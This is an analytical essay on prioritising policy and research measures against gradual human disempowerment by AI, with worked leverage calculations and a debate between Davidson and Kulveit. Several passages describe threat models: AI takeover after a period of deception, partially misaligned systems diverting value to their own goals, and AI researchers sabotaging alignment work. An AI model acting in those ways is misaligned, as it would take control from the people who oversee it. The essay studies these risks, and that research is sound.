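# How to Rank Measures Against Gradual Human Disempowerment by Payoff and Tractability

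## What gradual disempowerment is and what has been proposed against it

Gradual disempowerment is the possible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people step by step. This would not require anyone to seize power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published online in January 2025. The same researchers published a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

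The worry has since spread beyond specialists. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) explained it to a general audience. In late 2026 an OpenAI employee said in a lecture at Harvard that many people in the technology industry expect human primacy to end but rarely say so. The lecture became Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*.

### The argument

The argument starts from a loose but real fit between large social systems and the people who live in them. Kulveit and colleagues call this fit alignment, which they define as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want". AI researchers mostly use the word for a single AI system that does what its makers or users intend, but here it also covers economies, states and cultures. Kulveit and colleagues claim that certain mechanisms keep these systems roughly in line with human wants, and that AI could weaken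 those mechanisms. They do not claim that the systems are just or that they serve everyone.

Some of the mechanisms are deliberate, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The more important ones, on this account, are side effects of people being needed. An economy needs workers, so money goes to people, who spend it on things they like. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Coffee, for example, can reach drinkers without anyone caring about them, because farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it for pay, and the drinkers can pay because they too do work that someone wants done.

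States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to that dependence. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Culture also depended on people. Ideas and customs used to spread only through them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others, which put a rough limit on the harm. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly read cultural works could pass on an idea whether or not it benefits people.

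Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. AI may remove the need for human workers because it could become a better substitute for human thought across nearly all tasks. An example from CBS News shows why even a well-meaning employer would replace her workers. The owner of a hammer factory likes her staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and far more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must do the same or close.

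Kulveit and colleagues add some less obvious pressures. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions raise the cost of employing people and have few equivalents for AI. Once workers and firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which hastens the takeover. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a later stage in which a corporate board overrules its AI advisers and the share price plummets because the AI systems had the better strategy. Humans are still formally in charge at that stage, but using their authority does too much financial damage to be a practical option.

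AI could also worsen existing faults. Where a market or government rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than human staff have.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not keep one another in check, because influence between them can run in any direction. A government can regulate a runaway market, but companies can also use their money to shape policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same motive and more money, and each success in politics or public opinion would make the next replacement easier. On this argument, the loss would be hard to reverse because people would need one healthy system from which to repair the others.

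Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable, even rich, while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in human extinction, though other writers doubt that it would reach all of humanity.

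### A state that lives on AI profits

Tax revenue shows the mechanism most plainly. *The Intelligence Curse*, an April 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, reports that in 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a state collects 100 units of revenue, of which 11.5 come from companies and the other 88.5 rise and fall with what its people earn.

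The government considers a schooling programme that costs 5 units a year and would eventually raise earnings by 10%. The programme would bring in 8.85 units of extra tax, so it pays for itself, and even a finance minister who didn't care about children would approve it.

If AI takes over most paid work, revenue is still 100 units, but 75 come from taxes on AI profits and 25 from people. (Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil.) The same programme costs 5 units and brings in 2.5, assuming schooling still raises anyone's wages. The minister would do better to spend the money on power stations for data centres. The citizens' bargaining position also weakens, because a general strike or a tax revolt used to threaten 88.5 units of revenue and now threatens 25.

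The government could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but it would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of serving people from the economy to the state, just as the state's own reasons to serve them are weakening.

The oil states show that a government can lose a reason to invest in its people, but not that it will always stop investing. Drago and Laine themselves quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway, which takes about 30% of its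 state revenue from oil, has done better than either, but it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to be a harder test, because oil eventually runs out and people are still needed to extract it.

### Takeover, coups and the intelligence curse

Most research on catastrophic AI risk has dealt with AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment. In a takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, perhaps after a period of deception. The main technical answer is to align individual AI systems so that they have no such goals. Kulveit and colleagues consider this insufficient against gradual disempowerment because obedient systems can still replace the labour that gave people influence.

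In a coup, by contrast, a small group of people deliberately seizes power. AI makes this easier by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse. The result is power concentration, in which a few people hold most of the power. This is bad for everyone else, but some humans still hold power.

The intelligence curse is closer to gradual disempowerment, and many writers conflate the two. Drago and Laine use the term for the claim that powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people once AI labour replaces human labour. They model it on the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off increasingly senior staff, until capital, resources and control over AI matter far more than human talent. States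 and companies then have little to gain from educating, paying or listening to ordinary people.

Laine has said that gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse "are not equivalent". He was commenting on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked possible measures by their payoff relative to their difficulty. Laine considers gradual disempowerment broader because it includes subtle changes in culture, while the intelligence curse concerns the effects of economic, political and military incentives. He would also count AI-enabled coups as the most sudden and dramatic form of the curse.

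Tom Davidson, whose research on coups Laine mentions, categorizes the risks differently. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he treats the loss of incentives and the coup as importantly different routes to power concentration, and he finds the coup more worrying because it would concentrate power further. The distinction matters when choosing measures, because limits on who can command a military AI system are meant to prevent a coup but do little for a worker whose taxes the state no longer needs.

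### The proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups. The first is measurement. Governments and researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular media that they create. The complexity of legislation might also roughly indicate whether people can still understand their own laws. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, suggests the simpler measure of how often people override an AI system's recommendation. He adds that this count would miss the influence a system has when it makes no decision but chooses which options people see.

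Measurement helps only if someone acts on it. The second group of measures would limit AI influence directly, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenues progressively and encouraging cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each limit gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A country that adopts strict limits when others do not may also fall behind them.

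The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) develops one of these ideas into a tax on AI use, counted in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It urges legislators to pass such taxes now, before governments lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The paper overstates the oil analogy by listing Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. A tax on AI can pay for schools and incomes, but it also makes the state depend more on AI for revenue, which is the change that weakens citizens. Whether the tax helps depends on who controls the money it raises.

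Proposals in the third group would strengthen human influence. They include faster and more representative democratic processes, a requirement that people be able to understand AI outputs in fields such as law and science, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that advocate for a person's interests and can keep up with competitors. These delegates are a form of AI representative, an AI system aligned to one person that advises and acts for that person. Kulveit and colleagues warn that more human control is not automatically an improvement, because a direct democracy might leave the state more exposed to cultural changes caused by AI.

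The fourth group, system-wide alignment, is more a research programme than a policy. It aims to work out how a civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests, drawing on fields such as institutional economics and systems ecology. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

Drago and Laine organise their own plan around three verbs: avert, diffuse, democratise. They want to remove the dangers that would justify central control of AI, spread its benefits and control widely, and tie institutions more closely to citizens. The main proposals in *The Intelligence Curse* are these:

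- Harden societies against AI-assisted catastrophes, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software.
- Build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that companies and states need people for longer.
- Put AI in more hands through cheap and open-source models, computing power that people control themselves, and easy customisation for small businesses.
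- Align AI systems in fine detail to individual users, so that each person's agents earn income for that person and rely on his or her judgement.
- Ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, serving as senior executives or sitting on company boards.
- Develop "digital advocates", AI systems that let policymakers assess the values and opinions of a population.
- Reform campaign finance and anti-corruption law, and speed up courts and legislatures so that they can still check an executive branch that uses AI.
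- Prepare a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that would hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay a set percentage directly to citizens.

The two catalogues overlap, most clearly on AI representatives and on keeping AI systems from owning things. Drago and Laine put much of their hope in technology that keeps people economically useful, and they doubt that institutional reforms alone would hold once the incentives behind them are gone. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the connections between societal systems, and write that a robust response needs progress in all four of their groups of measures.

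That advice is hard to follow with limited resources. The list ranges from wastewater monitoring to a new science of civilisation, and Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Douglas later wrote, in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, that the paper was mostly about how things might go wrong, while much of the interest it drew was in solutions. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on where their work would do the most good, calls it "unclear what the best interventions are" and recommends more research. But researchers, campaigners and legislators are already choosing what to work on, and time they spend on one measure is unavailable for the others. They need a standard for deciding which measures should come first.

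## Leverage: benefit relative to difficulty

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt ranks measures by leverage, which is their payoff relative to the difficulty of achieving them. A campaign that could prevent half the harm may therefore rank below one that could prevent a fiftieth, if the first would almost certainly fail or would occupy everyone in the field for a decade.

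Greenblatt gives no formula. People who advise donors and job-seekers developed the best-known one to compare whole problems, such as malaria and climate change. Ranking measures that address a single problem requires a different version, but people arguing over priorities often use the original's vocabulary.

### The formula for comparing problems

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote a version with exact definitions in late 2014, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. His version has three factors:

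- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional rise in resources.
- Neglectedness is the proportional rise in resources per extra unit of resources. The unit can be a dollar or a year of someone's work.

Multiplying them gives:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional rise) × (proportional rise ÷ extra unit) = good done ÷ extra unit

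"Share solved" and "proportional rise" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Suppose that solving the whole problem would do 1,000 units of good, so each 1% of it is worth 10, and that a 1% rise in effort solves 0.05% of the problem. If the field has 100 workers, one more is a 1% rise and does 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good. If it had 1,000 workers and the other two factors stayed the same, one more would be a 0.1% rise and would do 0.05 units.

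The middle terms cancel, so anyone who can already estimate how much good one more worker would do doesn't need the three factors. The factors help when that amount is hard to estimate directly but its parts are easier, for example when someone has counted a disease's victims and the researchers working on it.

### Logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures tractability as the fraction of the remaining problem that would be solved by doubling direct effort. Doubling is a convenient unit because users of the framework usually assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling solves about the same further share of the problem. A newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, compares two problems that receive $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Doubling the effort might solve 10% of either problem,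 but it costs ten times as much for the second, so each extra dollar solves ten times as large a share of the first.

One reason to expect this shape is uncertainty about how hard a problem is. Suppose solving it could take anywhere from ten to ten million years of one person's work, and the amount required is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range. The range contains about 20 doublings. Before any work begins, each doubling of the total work has the same chance of reaching the solution, about 5%, whether it goes from 10 years to 20 or from one million to two million.

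Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to fields that contain many separate problems, where people tend to solve the easiest ones first. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States also follow it, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

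If returns are logarithmic, problems should differ less in tractability than people tend to suppose. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) starts with a problem where doubling the effort is expected to solve 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to make the same progress. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved at all are more tractable than that, even one as hard as founding a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. Most problems therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. If one problem is 300 times larger than another, someone who dismisses it because it looks hard needs a special reason.

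For example, Kwa notes that returns may not be logarithmic, the problem may be impossible in principle, or nobody may have a plan of attack. The last of these may apply to gradual disempowerment. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd lists gradual disempowerment among emerging issues on which the right person might do even more good than on his top three problems. But he also writes that there are "no convincing proposals" to stop economic competition from marginalising human interests. A problem can therefore look very promising in the formula even when every known measure against it looks weak.

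The logarithmic assumption is also least secure in young fields. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic near the start of a field, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found square-root growth in new fields, although it measured progress only roughly, by counting leading contributors. Doubling the effort halves the value of the next worker if returns are logarithmic, but cuts it by only 29% if they follow a square root, so it matters less how few people already work on something. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy also used a flatter curve than the logarithm in 2021 to model the returns to GiveWell's grants. On that curve, doubling the spending lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%.

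### From problems to measures

80,000 Hours suggests using the same three questions to compare projects within one area, such as research into malaria and research into HIV. This works well enough because malaria and HIV are themselves problems that we can easily picture solving. A tax on AI use, however, is a way of acting on a problem, and may be able to solve only a small part of that problem.

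Lizka Vaintrob examines this difficulty in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), whose title abbreviates the three factors and "back-of-the-envelope calculations". She points out that there can be a limit to what an approach can achieve, however much effort goes into it. She thinks no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable close to zero. Similarly, statisticians could track AI's share of GDP perfectly and people could still lose their influence. Kwa's hundredfold range doesn't rule this out, because it covers problems that effort can eventually solve, whereas a particular measure may have no effect at all.

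Estimates also go wrong when the importance and neglectedness figures cover different things. Vaintrob's example is "improving institutional decision-making". An enthusiast might count the full benefit of better decisions by institutions, but count only the people who describe their work by that phrase, leaving out everyone else who helps institutions decide well. Someone could make the same mistake with AI representatives by crediting them with the entire value of keeping humans in power, then counting only the few researchers who use the term and ignoring what AI companies spend on personal assistants.

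Vague definitions inflate scores too. Suppose a charity that plans to vaccinate 100 people redefines its mission to include another 100,000 in a war zone, whom it has almost no way of reaching. Importance rises about a thousandfold. An evaluator who trusts the hundredfold range divides tractability by at most 100, so the project's score rises at least tenfold even though the charity still vaccinates the same 100 people. Vaintrob calls this the "cause-stuffing pump". Proposals for a science of how whole civilisations stay aligned with human interests are vulnerable to this inflation, because the mission covers nearly everything that could go wrong and the available work may address very little of it.

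Her remedies are to shrink the problem to the part that the approach can reach, or to drop the three factors and estimate effects and costs directly. For measures against one risk, the direct estimate is simpler:

leverage = p × s × V ÷ C

Here p is how much the effort raises the chance of achieving the measure, and s is the share of the risk that the measure would remove if achieved. V is the value at stake, meaning the expected harm from gradual disempowerment without the measure, and C is the cost of the effort. The payoff is s × V. Difficulty can lower p, raise C, or do both.

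The term p is the increase in probability that a measure causes. If companies have a 90% chance of building some tool anyway and a campaign raises this to 92%, the campaign gets credit for 2 percentage points, not the full 92%.

This version has no separate term for neglectedness. If few people work on a measure, easy opportunities may remain, but these should already raise p or lower C. There may also be no such opportunities. 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others are neglecting the area for bad reasons. Others may have good reasons, such as having tried and given up or having found nobody to fund. One commenter on Kwa's post investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and could not find a single organisation working on it.

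Giving neglectedness its own score can also lead to double counting. Robert Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes evaluations in which one observation largely determined the result. Suppose only five people are trying to set up a public register of assets that AI systems control. The proposal scores well on neglectedness, on importance because the gap is still there, and on tractability because nobody has used up the easy opportunities. An evaluator who adds up the three scores counts the small number of people working on it three times.

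Some measures have no effect until they are complete. A ban on AI ownership of assets that fails by one vote in the legislature protects nobody. "Good done per share solved" is close to meaningless for such a measure, since all the benefit comes from the last 1% of progress. Another reply to Kwa gives the example of vaccines at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when going from $1 million to $2 million would not noticeably have raised the chance of vaccinating billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The direct formula can handle this if the estimate covers the whole campaign, including its total cost and the total change in the chance of success. A donor who supplies a fiftieth of the budget does not necessarily produce a fiftieth of the benefit. The donation may achieve nothing if the rest of the money never comes, or much more if it persuades others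 to give.

### Two invented measures

Suppose 1,000 units of harm are at stake. One group wants an international treaty that keeps AI systems from controlling companies. The treaty would remove 40% of the risk, but 50 person-years of work would give it only a 1% chance of adoption. Another group wants a national rule that makes large companies disclose which major decisions they leave to AI. The rule would remove only 1% of the risk, but 10 person-years of work would give it a 50% chance of adoption.

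| | Treaty | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if achieved (s × V) | 400 | 10 |
| Added chance of success (p) | 1% | 50% |
| Expected benefit (p × s × V) | 4 | 5 |
| Cost in person-years (C) | 50 | 10 |
| Leverage, per person-year | 0.08 | 0.5 |

A year of work on the disclosure rule does about six times as much good as a year of work on the treaty, even though the treaty's payoff is 40 times as large.

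Ranking by ease alone, meaning the chance of success divided by the cost, happens to give the right order here. It puts the disclosure rule 250 times ahead of the treaty, but it ignores how much risk each measure removes. If companies filed reports that hardly anyone read, and the rule removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, it would be just as easy to pass, but its leverage would fall to 0.05 and the treaty would be the better choice. People who choose measures because they are achievable can spend years getting them adopted while barely reducing the risk.

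The calculation treats a small chance of a large benefit as equal to a proportionally smaller benefit that is certain. 80,000 Hours also scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, but acknowledges that risk-averse people may value the two differently.

The inputs are a more serious difficulty. Nobody can tell by inspection whether a treaty has a 1% or a 5% chance, and the treaty would rank ahead of the original disclosure rule at any chance above 6.25%. The useful question is therefore whether its chance is above or below roughly 6%. Finding such break-even points is probably the best use of the formula. Vaintrob warns that such estimates can become "conclusion-laundering", in which authors restate their opinions as numbers without adding evidence, and recommends varying the inputs to see whether the answer changes. 80,000 Hours is reasonably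 confident in its comparisons of problems only when the scores differ by a factor of about 100 or more. By that standard, a sixfold gap is too small to rank two measures with reasonable confidence.

Direct estimates are hardest for political advocacy, where circumstances keep shifting, and for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. 80,000 Hours gives this difficulty as its main reason for using the three factors instead. Most measures against gradual disempowerment are one or the other. The direct formula avoids the confusions over boundaries and double counting, but its inputs are still guesses.

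Leverage also concerns the next unit of effort, not how much society should spend in total. The post *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it* imagines two people who disagree about a risk. One thinks an extra worker would be ten times as useful as the other does, but expects the usefulness to run out after about a hundred recruits. The other thinks the problem is much harder, and so may think humanity should invest some 10,000 times as much in it. A ranking by leverage can therefore guide the next volunteer or donor, but a measure that ranks low today could still deserve a large public budget.

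### Greenblatt's ranking

Greenblatt's May 2025 post remains the main explicit attempt to rank measures against gradual disempowerment. It is partly a reply to Raymond Douglas. Commenting under *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Greenblatt wrote that his own post set out some disagreements with Douglas's list. His top three are:

1. Mandatory interoperability, a legal duty or industry norm that would make AI companies give third parties deep enough access to customise and realign their models. Many firms could then compete to offer models that serve their users well.
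2. AI representatives for individual people, available before those people have lost their influence.
3. Societal awareness of what AI can do, through transparency, demonstrations of capabilities and continuing public release of new models.

He adds that companies should release models more often, so that the public's AI representatives are not far behind the systems the companies use internally.

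Greenblatt thinks several other popular proposals would do some good but offer less leverage:

| Measure | Greenblatt's reason for ranking it lower |
|---|---|
| Spreading AI through the economy and making human workers with AI more competitive | Companies already have huge incentives to do it, and it may barely prolong the period in which people add economic value |
| Emulated human minds and advanced brain–computer interfaces | They might help against misaligned AI but otherwise look worse than AI representatives |
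| Open-source and locally run AI | It is hard to keep competitive with the big AI companies, and dangerous at high levels of capability |
| AI-assisted contracts, coordination and government processes | They would help preserve the rule of law but are tricky to advance now |
| Redistributing wealth and keeping democracy | Both seem good but are probably less leveraged to work on now |
| Research into "civilizational alignment" | It is relatively hard, and AI representatives could do it later as needed |

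He takes no position on research into how the risk might unfold. He also leaves out work on misalignment, biological weapons and power grabs because it is not specific to gradual disempowerment.

His reasons concern different parts of the formula. Tools for human workers have a low p because the market will supply them anyway. Open-source AI has a low chance of success, and it also carries a danger that the formula omits and that should be subtracted from the benefit. He argues that civilisational alignment will become easier if people wait. He gives almost no reasoning for his verdict on redistribution and democracy, so a reader who disagrees has few arguments to respond to.

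The top three also depend on one another. Greenblatt says his views assume that aligned AI representatives would mostly solve the problem by helping people use the power they now have, so s is close to 1 for representatives in the formula. Interoperability is valuable partly because it makes good representatives easier to build, and awareness is valuable partly because it creates demand for both. If representatives would remove only a tenth of the risk, all three measures would be less valuable, and some that he ranked lower might overtake them. Several commenters on the post doubted that representatives would do much for people who already have little money or power.

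Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post, described it as much less careful than his usual work, and said he did not plan to engage with the comments. The post gives no probabilities or costs, so readers would have to invent figures to find break-even points in his ranking. It is best read as a set of informed guesses, which are useful because he names what he would drop and usually says why.

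Greenblatt also calls these measures the best options only for someone who is worried about gradual disempowerment, and he does not recommend them over work on other risks. He works on misalignment himself, because he thinks it is pretty likely to disempower all humans. V is the same for all measures aimed at the same risk, so it doesn't affect their order. It does matter when comparing them with work on a different risk, so a person could accept Greenblatt's whole ranking and still reasonably decide to work on none of the measures.

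## Payoff: what would be lost, by whom, and how likely

The leverage formula uses one number for the value at stake. For gradual disempowerment, that number is a sum over several ways people could lose influence. These ways differ in how bad they are, how likely they are and which measures would prevent them.

### Three outcomes

In the most complete version of disempowerment, all humans lose influence, including presidents, billionaires and the heads of AI companies. In another version, power concentration, most people lose influence while a few keep it. In a third, people stay comfortable, even rich, but voting, protesting and campaigning no longer change any important decision.

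People could live comfortably and still suffer a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of humanity's influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way of regaining it, even if people survive and prosper. Delegating tasks to AI does not by itself meet this definition. For example, a city that lets an AI system run its buses has lost little if the council can still replace the system.

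The outcomes can overlap, since a comfortable population might live under a small elite or under institutions that nobody directs. An estimate therefore has to count each possible future only once. The figures below are invented, and 100 units stand for the whole value of the future.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human keeps influence | 1% | 100 | 1 |
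| A few people keep it | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| People are rich but politically powerless | 10% | 10 | 1 |

A ban on AI systems owning assets mainly addresses the first row, the loss of all human influence, because it keeps property in human hands but does not stop a few people from holding all of it. Limits on who can command military AI mainly address the second row, rule by a few. If each measure halved the probability in its row, the ban would avert 0.5 units of expected loss and the command limits would avert 2. But if rule by a few counted as a loss of only 5 units, the command limits would avert 0.25 and the ban would have the larger payoff. The two payoffs are equal when rule by a few is a tenth as bad as the loss of all human influence.

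### Would everyone lose influence?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives the first row little weight. He accepts that AI could take influence from most people, but he thinks the convincing routes either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans in power. He makes this case separately for the economy, culture and the state.

Davidson expects human wages to disappear, but not income from capital, which humans own. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push those wages down to roughly the price of the computing power the systems run on, because companies can quickly make more computing power and run more systems. The systems would then have little left to save, and governments could tax what they did save. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems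 own property, because an owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

Kulveit replied that income from property depends on a state that enforces property rights, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. He also argued that money can belong to someone in name only. For example, Britain's tax authority descends from bodies that began collecting customs for the monarch in about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in those duties and could spend the revenue. Today the agency still collects money in his name, but he has almost no control over it. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

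The same person pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That example is now dated, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* mentions Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. Another commenter noted that such rules restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones, so the rules would favour the humans with access. These replies show that ordinary people's property could become insecure or give them little control, but they are weaker evidence that AI systems, rather than a few rich people, would end up with the wealth.

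On culture, Davidson argues that AI may produce most films, news and ideas, but humans with money will still decide what sells. He expects some people to fall for addictive or harmful material, visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish.

Kulveit thinks this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous accounts on US political Twitter, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, which he says influence even Elon Musk. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, although a company that owns such systems may tell them to attract as many clicks as possible. Another commenter doubted that the volume of AI output would determine which ideas people adopt. If 1% of AI systems could already make material about as engaging as people can absorb, the other 99% would gain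 little advantage, and people could choose the ideas they found more appealing.

Davidson finds it hardest to picture humans losing all influence over the state. He argues that a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and that if alignment works, they will have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them of disaster. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them make agreements.

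Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control such institutions even now. In his view, the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves the institution, and the institution's AI would serve the institution too. Officials would rubber-stamp what the AI proposed. Making the AI loyal to a president instead would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why the leaders would not foresee this and change the AI's goals.

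Kulveit's comparison with the monarchy also has a weakness because, as another commenter pointed out, English kings lost their powers partly through force. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to others. By that analogy, AI systems would overthrow some governments by force and others would then surrender, which looks more like a conventional AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

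Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who takes a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI take over his domain afterward. Rivals would then have to take similar deals to keep up. Agreements to prevent this could fail because the parties have no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

Much of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with such systems. If "aligned" instead means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the danger depends on misalignment. Even under the first, weaker definition, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment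 than about power-seeking AI, so agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute.

### How likely is it?

Davidson guesses that all humans losing influence despite technical alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. The first two rows of the table above use that ratio. He based it on a couple of days' work that he called very rough, and he gave no absolute probabilities. A co-author of the original paper objected that a risk need only be plausible enough to be worth considering. That is a fair standard for deciding whether to study a risk, but the payoff from preventing it is still ten times smaller if the risk is ten times less likely.

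Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, while hundreds of other firms adapt AI for customers. The systems do not seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and using them brings a large competitive advantage. To justify what they are doing, people come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, stop caring about the world 20 years ahead, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their status. Eventually, owners can compete only by using superintelligent systems that give them a tiny share of the value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own goals.

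The leaders in this story are too numerous and too hostile to one another to coordinate. They also cannot delegate coordination to AI, because one country's system would have to inspect the code and training data of another's to check whether it will keep a promise. The second country will not allow the inspection, because nobody has verified the first country's system either.

Davidson found the story coherent but thought such large changes in belief unlikely, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and people in this future may live very long lives. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch. Davidson also doubted that partial misalignment would last, because companies could assign the problem to millions of AI researchers that think more than a hundred times faster than humans.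 These systems would either help fix the problem or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be a more familiar kind of AI risk.

He then considered the same story assuming alignment is solved. Companies could build truthful AI but find that customers prefer flattery, and eventually deceive themselves about what they are selling. The few people who insist on truthful AI might hold less than 1% of the wealth and lose every vote. He found this "more convincing than I expected", but still didn't think the risk was large. AI systems would need to be accurate wherever people could check them, and that accuracy might carry over to harder questions.

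Organised resistance could lower the probability of all three outcomes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens the decline while leaving out feedback that would slow it. He argues that societies do not usually slide towards disaster without opposition, and that people may react to what they expect AI to do before it does it. He gives no probabilities. Strikes lose their force once employers stop needing workers, so the timing of resistance matters. Jedlička thinks resistance could also lead to major social conflict, which would itself be a harm.

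A survey of experts gives a narrower gap than Davidson's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant harm such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

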